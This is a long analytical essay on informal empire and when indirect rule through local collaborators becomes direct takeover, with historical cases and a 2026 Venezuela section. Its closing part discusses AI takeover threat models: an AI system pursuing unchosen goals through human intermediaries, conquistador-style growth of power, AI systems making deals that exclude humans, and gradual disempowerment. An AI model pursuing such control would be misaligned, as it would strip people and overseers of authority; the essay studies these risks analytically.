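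| | Caribbean and Central America, 1898–1932 | Western Europe, 1945–55 | Middle East, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the allied group's aims were to American aims | Moderately close | Close | Far apart |
| Cost of supporting the group | Low | Moderate | High |
| Cost to the United States of a war | Low | High | Moderate |
| Cost of replacing a leader | Low | High | Moderate |
| What Lake expected | Indirect rule, with frequent changes of leader and some coercion | Indirect rule, or possibly domestic rule | Indirect rule, with coercion or domestic rule if support became too expensive |

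The size of the allied group affects how the population sees the arrangement. If the group is large, a government can win elections with foreign support, and most people may hardly notice the hierarchy. Lake's example is Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's chancellor from 1949 to 1963. If the group is small, its leader has to rule without the majority's consent, as the US-backed president Adolfo Díaz did in Nicaragua. People then come to resent the foreign patron as well as the leader.

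Weaker countries appear to gain protection by giving up some sovereignty. Lake's earlier article, *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007), compared a large number of countries and found that those in hierarchical relationships spent significantly less of their income on defence. But national averages do not show whether the opposition in those countries thought this a good exchange. Fordham, reviewing Lake's 2024 book, notes that support for one faction leaves its opponents worse off and is likely to make them hostile to the dominant state. Supporting a faction may also be expensive, and the ally may drag its patron into conflicts. Fordham found the theory persuasive but thought that Lake's own cases also showed other processes.

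In the invented example, this support corresponds to the collaborator's cost of 10, not to *G*. If that cost rises to 30 while direct rule still costs 50, the threshold for takeover falls from 2/3 to 1/3. An unpopular collaborator can therefore lose his position by becoming too expensive, even if he never fails to deliver. Lake's model does not include annexation as an outcome, so it explains why the United States supported or replaced foreign governments better than it explains why the United States annexed Hawaii.

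### Why troops arrive and then leave

Dominant powers often send in an army, punish somebody and go home. Eight powers did this in China in 1900. A choice between permanent influence and permanent rule cannot account for it, but a model by two economists can. Padró i Miquel and Yared, in *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (2012), consider a government, the principal, that wants to limit disturbances such as riots, raids or tax evasion. It relies on a local authority, the agent, who is better placed to prevent them. The two deal with each other again and again, under these assumptions:

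- In each period, the principal either leaves the task to the agent or intervenes and does it directly.
- The principal can see how large a disturbance is but not how hard the agent tried to prevent it. Large disturbances are more likely when the agent makes little effort, but they can also happen through bad luck.
- Both sides are better off when the agent works hard than when the principal intervenes. The principal would still rather intervene than leave the task to an agent who makes little effort.
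- When it intervenes, the principal can use more force than it needs to restore order. The extra force hurts the agent and costs the principal something, but does not reduce disturbances.
- Neither side can bind itself to act in a particular way later, and both care a good deal about the future.

If the principal and the agent met only once, the agent would make little effort, and the principal, expecting this, would intervene with as little force as possible. Repeated dealings allow them to do better. After the first intervention, they alternate between cooperation and intervention. During cooperation, the principal stays out and the agent works hard, until a disturbance exceeds a certain size. The principal then intervenes with extra force. In each later period, there is some chance that it withdraws and cooperation resumes.

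The agent has been working hard throughout the cooperative phase, so the disturbance that brings the army is bad luck. The principal punishes the agent anyway, because an agent who expected forgiveness would stop trying. Costly interventions therefore occur even when the two sides are following the best arrangement available to them.

The interventions are temporary because the principal cannot commit itself in advance. If it could, it would threaten to occupy the country forever, and would seldom have to carry out so severe a threat. But the agent would not believe this threat, because once inside the country the principal would prefer to stop using the expensive extra force. The principal will use this force only if it expects the agent to cooperate afterwards. The more force it uses, the sooner that cooperation has to begin, so harsher interventions are shorter.

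The principal balances force against duration by comparing its own loss from each with the agent's loss. Suppose that a little more force would leave the principal worse off by 1 and the agent by 2, while another period of intervention would leave each of them worse off by 3 than cooperation would. The principal should then use more force and leave earlier, because force does more harm to the agent for each unit the principal loses. Each increase in force does less additional harm than the last, and the best level is the one at which the ratio of the principal's loss to the agent's is the same for more force as for a longer intervention.

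In Padró i Miquel and Yared's model, interventions become harsher, shorter and more frequent if it becomes harder for the agent to keep order, perhaps because his own people turn against the task. If force becomes easier for the principal to use, or disturbances hurt it more, interventions become harsher but less frequent. When both sides are extremely patient, the principal almost never has to intervene. If the principal can replace the agent easily enough, it removes him instead of sending an army to punish him. Payments to a successful agent can also make intervention unnecessary in the long run, though a series of large disturbances may still lead back to the cycle of punishment.

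Their clearest historical example is the Roman frontier on the Rhine. In AD 9 Arminius, a German noble with Roman citizenship, destroyed three legions. Roman armies took revenge in a brutal campaign from 14 to 16, until the emperor Tiberius recalled their commander and returned to diplomacy. German raids and Roman punitive expeditions followed in 21, 42 and 50. Rome later made a nephew of Arminius king of his tribe. The example fits the cycle well, but it does not test the model because the authors chose it as an illustration.

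The model explains repeated intervention better than takeover. Permanent direct control can result if extra force adds too little to the punishment to be worth using. But the model's conditions stay the same from one period to the next, and Padró i Miquel and Yared acknowledge that it cannot explain how indirect control begins or ends. They say it has difficulty fitting the wars of decolonization. Egypt is another difficult case, since British troops arrived after a large disturbance and stayed for decades.

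### What the calculation leaves out

All these theories compare the dominant power's costs, but the simple formula leaves out several things that changed the outcome in real cases. Rivals are the easiest to add, because the risk that annexation would provoke a war or a boycott can be counted as a cost of direct rule. An extra 25 would raise *G* from 50 to 75 and rule out takeover altogether. A similar risk helped keep China, and to a lesser extent Argentina, independent. But a rival waiting to annex the country as soon as the collaborator fails can have the opposite effect, because the outside power then has more to lose from failure and a stronger reason to move first.

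Legitimacy is harder to include because it affects several terms in the formula at once. The formula treats *p*, the chance that the collaborator fails, as depending only on the collaborator, but the outside power can raise it by its own behaviour, as Britain and France probably did when they publicly backed Tewfik in 1882. Legitimacy also affects *G*, and its loss helped make colonies more expensive to hold after 1945.

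Governments don't know these numbers either. Suppose direct rule costs 50 and the true chance of failure is 0.4, but officials estimate it at 0.8. They take over and get 50 a year instead of the 66 that informal control would have yielded. Such mistakes are unlikely to cancel out, because the people who supply the estimates often want a particular answer. Colvin reported on Egyptian disorder while his post was at risk. Gladstone's government also underestimated *G*, since it planned for a short operation rather than an occupation.

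The most serious omission is the burden on the people under foreign rule, because *G* includes only what the dominant power pays. When Indian taxpayers paid for the army that held India, British rule looked cheap in London. Shifting the expense this way makes takeover more attractive in the formula but doesn't reduce the total. The Egyptians who died in the famine while Rivers Wilson collected overdue taxes would count only if their deaths led to a revolt. The formula may help predict what an empire will do, but it can't show that a takeover was justified.

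It also treats the dominant power as a single person who receives the benefits and pays the bills, which was not true of the empire Hobson described. A takeover can leave the dominant country worse off and still happen if the people who gain from it have enough influence over its government.

### Venezuela in 2026

Some commentators have applied the idea of indirect rule to recent American policy in Venezuela. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. The United States accepted his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, as interim president rather than replacing his government, and most of the old governing party stayed in power.

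Ahram Online's *Trump's imperialism without alibis* calls the US arrangement with Venezuela an informal receivership. The United States sells Venezuela's oil, puts the proceeds into accounts it controls and uses access to the money to discipline the local authorities, who still handle daily administration and keep order. The article considers colonial indirect rule the closest precedent. The comparison works well for revenue, where the arrangement resembles Aglen's hold over the Chinese customs after 1911. IPS Journal's *Adios sovereignty* likewise describes Venezuela as formally sovereign but dependent in practice, with Washington having the final say on strategic decisions.

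Rodríguez has to keep two bargains, one with Washington and one at home, as Robinson would have expected. Soon after President Trump endorsed her, according to the Journal of Democracy, she said that the Americans had "kidnapped" Maduro and demanded his release. The next day Trump warned that she might fare worse than Maduro if she did not do "what's right". She has since cooperated with Washington, including on an energy agreement in August that she assured Venezuelans did not infringe their sovereignty. In *Understanding and Anticipating Venezuelan Government Actions*, the security company Recorded Future expects her to cooperate in ways that preserve her party's rule and her standing with its other leaders.

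Lake's theory fits Venezuela less well. The allied group in his theory wants much the same policies as the dominant state and needs help against its opponents at home, whereas Rodríguez's party had opposed the United States for years. Trump's threat looks more like coercion in Lake's sense, although control of the oil money also lets Washington reward Rodríguez. The capture of Maduro resembles the case in Padró i Miquel and Yared's model in which replacing an agent costs less than a long intervention.

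The American government may not have made any such calculation. Vigil (2026), in *Trump’s Venezuela Policy Isn’t Any Clearer a Month After Maduro’s Capture*, found that much of its plan seemed improvised, apart from its determination to control oil sales. The burden on the United States could also grow. CSIS's *From Regime Change to Regime Management* calls Venezuela a "managed liability", because Washington will bear the responsibility if violence escalates, and says that more military action will almost certainly be necessary. The United States has also been working with the opposition. An opposition negotiator who returned to Caracas for talks with the government said that she had come at Washington's invitation, as GZERO Media's *Is Venezuela’s transition beginning under Washington’s script* reports. If the talks produce a new government that can keep order, the United States will have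 found another collaborator without having to rule Venezuela itself.

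## What the cases share and where they differ

The American arrangement in Venezuela could still end in several ways, so it is harder to compare than the older cases, whose endings are known. Governments calculated few of the costs in this table at the time, so the cost column is a rough judgement.

| Case | Intermediaries | What they delivered | What failed | Who pressed for a change | Rivals nearby | Cost of direct rule | Result |
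|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awadh, 1856 | The king | Territory and loyalty | Order in the countryside | Dalhousie | No | Apparently low | Annexation |
| Jhansi and three other lapsed states, 1848–56 | Princes | Loyalty, often tribute | Only the natural line of succession | Dalhousie | No | Low | Annexation |
| Hyderabad, 1853 | The Nizam | Pay for British-controlled troops | The payments | Dalhousie | No | High for the whole state, low for one province | Loss of Berar |
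| Egypt, 1882 | The Khedive and European controllers | Debt payments | The Khedive's control of his army | British officials in Cairo, then ministers in London | France | More than London expected | Occupation |
| Hawaii, 1893–98 | The monarchy, then Dole's government | Open trade and Pearl Harbor | The monarchy in 1893, nothing in 1898 | White residents, later McKinley | None with a comparable hold | Fairly low | Annexation |
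| China, 1911 | The Customs Service | Duties for foreign creditors | The dynasty | No powerful group in London | Japan and others | Very high | Foreign control of customs money |
| Argentina, 1890–93 | The government, landowners and merchants | Debt payments and open trade | Debt payments | Probably creditors, who wanted financial reform | The United States | Very high | Easier debt terms |
| India, 1939–47 | Congress ministers, princes, Indian officials and soldiers | Taxes, order and troops | Congress's cooperation, then trust in the armed forces | Indian nationalists | Japan, during the war | High and rising | Independence |
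| Gold Coast, 1948–57 | Chiefs, then Nkrumah's party | Order | The chiefs' authority | Nkrumah's party | No | Rising | Independence |

### Breakdown and takeover

Formal takeover could happen without a breakdown in collaboration. An adopted heir in Jhansi could have kept the old ruler's promises, and Dole's government was giving the United States nearly everything it wanted when Congress annexed Hawaii. The Hawaiian monarchy had fallen in 1893, which a defender of Robinson could call the breakdown, but its fall gave the United States a more cooperative government, and Washington waited five years to annex.

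Failure to pay was also a poor predictor of takeover. Egypt in 1876, Hyderabad before 1853 and Argentina in 1890 all clearly failed to pay, but Britain took no more than a province from any of them at the time. British troops reached Cairo six years after Egypt's default, by which time Egypt was paying again.

The breakdown of a local government was also not enough to bring formal rule. China's whole government fell in 1911, and in India after 1858 Britain repeatedly deposed princes without annexing their states. In these cases the outside power had a substitute to work with, such as the Customs Service in China or a deposed prince's cousin in India. In Argentina, Pellegrini replaced a discredited president without any foreign help. Urabi was a possible substitute in Egypt, but the British would not accept him.

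A better version of Robinson's rule might therefore be that a failed collaborator puts his country at risk when the outside power sees nobody else it is willing to work with. British officials in Cairo were already denouncing Urabi's movement before the invasion, which is evidence of such unwillingness in Egypt. But that is only one case, and it doesn't explain Jhansi or Hawaii.

Foreign pressure contributed to nearly every breakdown in the table, most clearly in Awadh and Egypt. But China also paid heavy indemnities and kept its sovereignty. Pressure therefore helps explain why local partners failed, but not which countries lost their independence.

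Reluctance in the metropole varied from one official to another. Dalhousie wanted to annex Awadh years before he did, while the Company's directors overruled him on annexing Karauli. Gladstone hesitated over Egypt, but Hartington and Northbrook did not. The best evidence of reluctance is a refusal to annex when annexation would have been easy, and the clearest example is Cleveland's withdrawal of the Hawaiian annexation treaty.

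Cleveland's refusal lasted only until his successor took office, whereas annexation is hard to undo. Even if most officials prefer informal control, a country that stays vulnerable for decades is likely to face one who prefers annexation. Governments did sometimes reverse an annexation, as Canning did in Ajaigarh, but not often enough to offset this effect.

### Four routes to formal rule

Robinson's theory describes one way in which informal influence gives way to formal rule. The cases suggest at least four:

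- The collaborator collapses, and the outside power steps in to protect what he used to deliver.
- Intermediaries capture the local state and then seek annexation for their own benefit.
- Policy changes at the centre, so that a partner who was acceptable before is no longer safe.
- A rival approaches, and the outside power annexes the country to keep it out.

Egypt is the case closest to a collapse. If collapse caused the takeover, trouble should appear in tax receipts or the army before anyone decides to take over, and easier terms should have had some chance of preventing it. The soldiers' revolt of 1881 meets the first condition. Whether easier terms would have worked is less clear, because the 1880 settlement had already lowered the interest on the debt.

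Hawaii is the clearest case of capture, because the residents who seized power had armed supporters and expected to gain from annexation. Aglen had extensive control over China's customs revenue, but he had no army, and the Chinese government could still dismiss him. He also had little to gain from annexation, because several powers supported his service partly as an alternative to dividing China among themselves. Algeria was already under formal rule, and its settlers used their influence in Paris to block reform and keep that rule in place. Intermediaries who capture a state probably push for whatever legal status protects them best.

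A change of policy at the centre should affect several partners at once, regardless of their conduct, and its effects should stop when the policy ends. The Indian lapses fit this pattern almost exactly, since most of those in Iyer's sample came under Dalhousie and none came after him.

Policy can also change because direct rule has become easier. In the Congolese villages that Henn and colleagues studied, as armed groups learned to govern, they needed the chiefs less. Spain's early rule in Mexico may be a similar case on a much larger scale. Spain first governed through the encomienda, a grant that let favoured colonists collect taxes and labour from the local population. Garfias and Sellars (2017) use data from different parts of Mexico to study the move to direct rule in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. They link it to population change, which affected the threat of rebellion and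 how much local elites resisted centralization. The comparison is limited because Spain already claimed sovereignty over Mexico and was changing only how it ruled.

Rivalry alone explains none of the takeovers in the table. Uganda is a better example of a takeover driven by rivalry, since Robinson and Gallagher argue that Britain wanted to keep other powers away from the Nile. Rivalry can also prevent a takeover. In China, it deterred annexation by making it dangerous for everyone, until Japan accepted the danger in 1931.

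The routes often combine. Dole's government offered Hawaii to the United States for five years, and the offer succeeded only when a president wanted to accept it. In Egypt a local collapse forced a divided cabinet to decide. Looking for a single cause in such cases is probably a mistake, but it is still worth asking whether the takeover would have happened if any one cause had been absent. Without McKinley, Hawaii might well have remained a small republic run by a white minority. If Dole's government had not existed, McKinley would have had to annex a monarchy against its will, which would have been much harder to present as a voluntary union.

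### Local institutions and indirect rule

All of these countries had some kind of central government except China, whose government had just fallen. Much of Africa had nothing comparable when Europeans partitioned it. In *Empires* (1986), Doyle made this difference central to his account of nineteenth-century imperialism. He associated "tribal peripheries" with formal empire and "patrimonial peripheries" with informal empire. In a patrimonial state, the ruler governs through officials who depend on him personally, as Egypt's did.

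Where no single authority covers a wide area, foreign merchants have nobody to guarantee safe passage on the roads or enforce debts, so a consul or naval officer starts doing this himself. A ruler like Ismail, by contrast, could sign a loan and order his officials to collect the taxes to repay it, so foreigners could work through him but could also bankrupt him.

According to a summary by Columbia Law School (2025), Doyle's book follows societies on the Nile and the Niger as they slowly became entangled with European powers, and also covers Ethiopia, which stayed independent. Ethiopia is a useful case because its army defeated an Italian invasion in 1896. Informal influence seems to work best on governments strong enough to deliver what foreigners want but too weak to refuse it. Gallagher and Robinson's examples of the United States and Russia also suggest this.

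Doyle's categories fit India less well. Awadh was a monarchy with a court and a revenue system, and Dalhousie annexed it anyway. "Tribal" is also a crude word for the societies it covers. *African Political Institutions and the Impact of Colonialism* (Bolt, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) points out that Igbo villages in what is now eastern Nigeria had no king but had elaborate councils. The villages had many political institutions, but no one person could bargain for them all.

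The political scientist John Gerring and three colleagues stated a more general version of the idea in *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule*. They placed arrangements between a dominant and a subordinate unit on a continuum from direct to indirect rule. They argued that, other things being equal, the more centralized the subordinate unit already is, the more indirectly the dominant one will rule it. They tested this on the age of imperialism and on present-day countries, where the dominant unit is a national government.

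This helps to explain why Britain kept so many princes and emirs. But Gerring and colleagues were explaining how much authority a dominant power delegates, not when it abandons a partner. A comparison between strong and weak states does not establish that a state whose central institutions decay will move towards direct rule, as Egypt did, because a decaying state may still have officials and tax records that a foreign power can use.

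The link between existing local institutions and the form of colonial rule also depended on the colonizer. In *Continuity or Change?* (2020), Müller-Crepon used local administrative data from eight British colonies in Africa. Where centralized institutions already existed, the British used less administrative effort and gave more power to local authorities. French colonies showed no such pattern. French colonization ended the ruling lines of seven in ten precolonial states, twice the share under British rule.

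Two empires treated similar African kingdoms quite differently. Müller-Crepon attributes the difference to France's centralized administrative model, republican ideology and greater administrative resources. This supports the view that policy at the centre matters independently of how well local partners perform, and counts against a purely local theory of collaboration.

To see what the British kept, Bolt and colleagues collected data on 463 local government units in eleven African countries around 1950 and compared them with the institutions that had existed there before colonial rule. A chief governed alone in only 17 percent of the local administrative units that the British called Native Authorities. Another 35 percent had a chief and a council, and 48 percent had only a council. Councils were most common where rulers had faced constraints before the British came. Hereditary elites or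 members chosen by local people dominated nearly all the councils.

British officials had a practical reason to leave such constraints in place. Creating a chief with invented powers often provoked discontent and expensive revolts, even if such a chief might seem easier to control. When officials did intervene, they more often combined local councils into larger ones.

Robinson usually described a single ruler trying to keep two bargains. In much of British Africa, the partner was instead a group whose members first had to agree with one another. A council may be slower to make promises, but the arrangement can probably survive the loss of one member. Historians who look only at whether a chief kept his followers could therefore miss why indirect rule lasted and how it failed.

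### Who appoints the intermediary

Treaties do not fully describe these relationships. Awadh's treaty of 1801 bound the king to follow British advice, but it gave the Resident no guidance on whom to trust at court. The political scientist Paul MacDonald argues in *Embedded authority* (2017) that hierarchy between states depends less on written law than on informal practices and subtle manipulation. In his account, a dominant power gains authority through its position in a network of relationships and shares that authority with intermediaries.

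MacDonald uses the terms access, brokerage and yoking. Access means a connection through which to influence decisions, such as a Resident had at an Indian court. Brokerage means standing between groups that have no other good way to deal with each other. Yoking means joining people or offices that were previously separate. The Company made itself a broker by forbidding Indian states to deal with one another, which made it hard for their princes to form an alliance against it. Aglen was also a broker, since foreign creditors and successive Chinese governments needed him to reach the customs money.

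This account can explain why two equally weak rulers fared differently when only one could turn to a neighbour or a second foreign bank. A balance of costs can miss that difference. It is less clear what evidence would count against the account, since any successful ruler can be assumed to have had useful connections. The account is most informative when historians can identify an intermediary's position before they know whether he succeeded.

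McConaughey, Musgrave and Nexon (2018), in *Beyond anarchy*, object to Lake's placing every relationship on a single scale from less control to more. They also ask whether the centre makes different terms with each partner, how freely the central authorities can act, and whether the centre or the local society puts people into office.

Whether the local government kept the right to appoint people separates several of the cases quite well. China and Argentina kept it, while Hawaii's king and Egypt's Khedive lost much of it years before the takeovers. But losing this right did not always lead to annexation. Britain's power to depose Indian princes after 1858 may even have made annexation less necessary.

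McConaughey and colleagues also question whether formal and informal rule can be sharply separated. They point out that the domestic institutions of Canada and Belize looked almost the same just before and just after independence. This makes some changes of control harder to date. The objection is much weaker for Awadh and Hawaii, where annexation had large practical effects.

### The cases that left few records

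Historians know Egypt and Hawaii well partly because they ended in occupation and annexation. They are less likely to write a book about a country that accepted foreign advice for eighty years and stayed formally independent. Bolt and colleagues criticize a similar problem in the study of colonial Africa, where influential works have relied on hand-picked cases, so nobody knows how typical those cases are.

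This can be misleading. Suppose, for example, that 40 countries are under informal influence. Local partners fail in 20 of them, and the outside power takes over five of those. It also takes over two of the 20 countries whose partners are reliable. The failure of local partners therefore raises the risk of takeover from 10 percent to 25 percent.

Now suppose that historians study all seven takeovers but only three of the 15 breakdowns that did not end in takeover. They will find that five of the eight breakdowns they know about, or 63 percent, ended in takeover. If they also study none of the 18 countries where a reliable partner stayed in power, they will find that both countries they know about with reliable partners lost their independence. They will greatly overestimate the danger of breakdown and see no sign that a reliable partner helped a country stay independent.

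The famous cases make takeover seem almost normal, and the best protection against that impression is to count every country or state where the same thing happened. In Iyer's sample, 50 rulers died without natural heirs between 1819 and 1884, and the British annexed only five of their states by lapse. Of the 39 defaults in the period that Flores Zendejas examined, at most four led to intervention on behalf of London's bondholders. By these counts, takeover was unusual. But each count covers only one kind of event, and neither measures how often rulers lost control of their armies or how often foreign powers responded by invading.

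Even complete lists would not remove the problem, because a takeover affects what people write down. Officials who want to justify an annexation describe mutinies, unpaid taxes and misrule in detail, while similar trouble in a country that nobody annexes may appear only in a consul's routine letters. Breakdown therefore looks more common before takeovers than it was. Records of debt payments and military pay are less prone to this bias, since clerks usually kept them for other reasons.

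Successful influence can leave even less evidence. If a finance minister drops a tariff because he expects foreign bankers to object, the bankers may never need to write to him. The overthrow in Hawaii, by contrast, led to two official American inquiries.

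## When AI influence through human institutions could become direct control

In all these cases the outside power consisted of people. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used the same history to ask whether AI systems, or the people who own them, could gain a similar hold over human institutions. They often mention the East India Company or the Spanish conquest of Mexico, but they disagree about who would be the conqueror.

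### Who would take the metropole's place

The outside power could be an AI system pursuing a goal that its developers and users had not chosen. It would work through people because it needed them to sign contracts, pass laws or repair machines. A company or government could also be the outside power, using AI to increase its own control. The AI would then be more like a Resident at an Indian court than like the East India Company itself. There might also be no outside power. People might hand over one task after another because machines did the work better or more cheaply, until they could no longer easily take it back.

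Writers usually compare the East India Company with other companies. DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* argues that the big technology firms have taken on attributes of sovereign states. It notes that the chip maker Nvidia, with about 42,000 employees, has a market value of more than $5 trillion, roughly Germany's annual output. This exaggerates Nvidia's likeness to a state, because market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, while annual output covers only one. Nvidia also has no army, whereas the East India Company used its army to conquer much of India.

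In a comparison summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025), the American political scientist Allison Stanger likens the Company's gradual colonization of India to the rapid entry into American government of DOGE, the cost-cutting body that the Trump administration set up in 2025. Her parallel is closer because it concerns access to a government's own systems. But an elected president gave DOGE its authority and could withdraw it, whereas the king of Awadh could not dismiss the Resident.

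A state could also be the metropole. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that if only one country had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, that country might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. At home, AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government impossible to remove.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and distinguishes whoever sets the goals from the system that carries them out. When a company uses AI to gain power, the company sets the goals. If an AI system sets the goals instead, its human partners become part of the system that carries them out.

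Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a port might let software schedule all its ships until its staff forget how to do it themselves. If the software then failed, the port could no longer unload ships, although nobody had taken it over. The theory of empire is little help in explaining such a case, because it assumes that somebody stands to gain from a takeover.

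### What the conquistadors had

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputes the idea that an AI system would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take power. He bases this on his earlier post about Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. The Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload, and many of Cortés's men gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

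Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process. A conqueror makes himself the leader whom people expect others to obey, and defeats his rivals one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next fight. Kokotajlo estimates that native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. He thinks an AI takeover would mostly not be military, but it could grow the same way from a small start.

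This is close to Robinson's view that Indians carried out and paid for the conquest of their own country. It helps explain how a small force can win, but is less useful for explaining how influence becomes direct administration. One reader replied that the Spaniards, who at first did not speak the local languages, left most native power structures in place after the conquest. They worked through local elites, took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and gave better treatment to the Tlaxcala, who had fought beside them. More direct control took an extremely long time to establish. In Mexico, Spain claimed sovereignty first and learned to do without local rulers later. An AI system or its owner might reverse this order, running an institution's daily business long before getting legal authority over it.

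Kokotajlo and his readers also disagreed about whether conquest pays. One reader thought a newly conquered region was a net cost, or close to it, for about a generation. Kokotajlo answered that if ruling territory usually cost more than it brought in, there would be no empires. But, as Hobson argued, an empire can lose money for a country while enriching the people who decide its policy. Another reader observed that large premodern empires rarely grew much beyond about 60 million people. The Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split within a generation.

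Famous cases like these tend to be successes. When asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Smallpox had also weakened both American empires, so the Spaniards' success is an uncertain guide to what a small, clever force can usually do.

Local allies of European powers did not always keep what they had gained by helping them. One suggestion in the discussion of *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* is that AI systems with different aims might still make a deal that excluded humans, just as European powers often made deals that excluded their native allies. The conventions that divided Africa are a good precedent for such a deal, but rivalry between the powers helped to keep China independent. Competition among AI systems, or among the companies that make them, could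 therefore either end in a deal that excluded humans or help humans stay independent.

### Partners who are no longer needed

The conquistadors needed their allies throughout. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what would happen if that kind of need disappeared.

They argue that people influence institutions both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and because institutions cannot work without them. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60 percent of national output, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. Officials and soldiers can question or refuse orders, and even a dictator needs people to staff the security police.

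If AI took over most of this work, a government would have much less practical reason to keep its citizens content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which relies on income from oil or similar sources. A rentier state needs less from its taxpayers and can use its money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

This can happen without anyone planning it, because firms that insist on close human oversight may lose business to firms that do not, and governments fear falling behind their rivals. Training a human expert takes years, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. AI systems also appeal to rulers because, if their owners can control them, the systems do not build up independent followings the way ambitious officials do.

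The obvious remedies may shift the problem without solving it. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people become richer but have less say in decisions. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. In the worst outcome, people can no longer secure even their basic needs.

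Kulveit and colleagues write about modern societies rather than empires, so treating officials, soldiers and workers as intermediaries in Robinson's sense is an inference. If they are, the paper's argument adds a route to direct control that his theory underplays. Robinson's collaborators lose their position when they cannot or will not deliver, but these intermediaries could lose theirs while still delivering, because somebody had found a cheaper way to get the same thing. In the threshold formula, the cost of direct rule would fall while the chance of failure stayed the same.

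European empires depended on local clerks and soldiers even after annexing a country, so they are not examples of rulers who needed nobody. The nearest example is in eastern Congo, where armed groups needed the chiefs less as the groups learned to govern. But the armed groups still needed villagers to grow food and pay taxes.

Being needed has often failed to protect people, which suggests a correction to the argument. Plantation owners needed their workers and still enslaved them, and colonial governments taxed millions of people who had no vote. People gained most when others needed their cooperation and they could withhold it. AI threatens this bargaining power, because a strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' work.

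Institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway earns a lot from oil and has remained democratic, probably because it was a democracy before it found any. A country that had strong courts and honest elections when it began to rely on AI might keep them for a long time. But Norway still needs human officials, soldiers and taxpayers, and a country that relied on AI might not, so Norway's example offers only limited reassurance.

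### How well AI persuades people

As long as an institution needs people, anyone who wants to act through it has to win their cooperation. Persuasion is one way to do this, and researchers have measured it quite thoroughly.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a non-political subject did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In later experiments AI also did better than professional canvassers. Compared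 with a neutral conversation, AI persuaded people to give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity, and the canvassers persuaded them to give about 7 pence more.

The advantage seems to come from speed and quantity. The AI wrote almost 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could rarely tell which claims were false.

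Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

Covert persuasion in ordinary use appears much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because people using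 a chatbot don't have to sit through an argument.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour as well as on opinions. American campaigns sent voters AI-written texts before the 2026 midterm elections, sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), but this is not evidence that the texts worked. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not appeared in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks it may be hard to turn that power into real influence. A shift of a point or two would be difficult to detect in an election, so the lack of evidence mainly counts against very large effects.

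On the question of the metropole, Hackenburg and colleagues' most relevant point is that even if both sides in a campaign had the same AI, the company that made it could decide which positions it argued for. That would give power to that company, whether or not its AI had any aims of its own.

These experiments tested members of the public, though, while the Residents in India influenced kings and ministers. The experiments did not test whether AI could persuade an official to give up authority or release money. The imperial cases also suggest that rulers cooperated because they wanted loans, troops or trade, and seldom because they were persuaded. An AI system that saves a ministry money gives it a similar reason to cooperate. AI therefore seems likely to gain more influence by being useful than by arguing well, though this too is an inference.

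### Advice, command and official titles

The American armed forces are already bringing AI into their chain of command. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2022 Department of Defense strategy for a system that gathers information from every part of the battlefield, interprets it and helps commanders act. AI is meant to help mainly with the second step, by organising and analysing the information so that commanders can decide faster. Defence contractors have also built software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes ways to find and strike targets.

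This shows that AI can influence which facts and options reach a commander, but it doesn't show that the commander has lost the power to refuse. That power may still weaken in practice if decisions must come too quickly for anyone to examine the advice.

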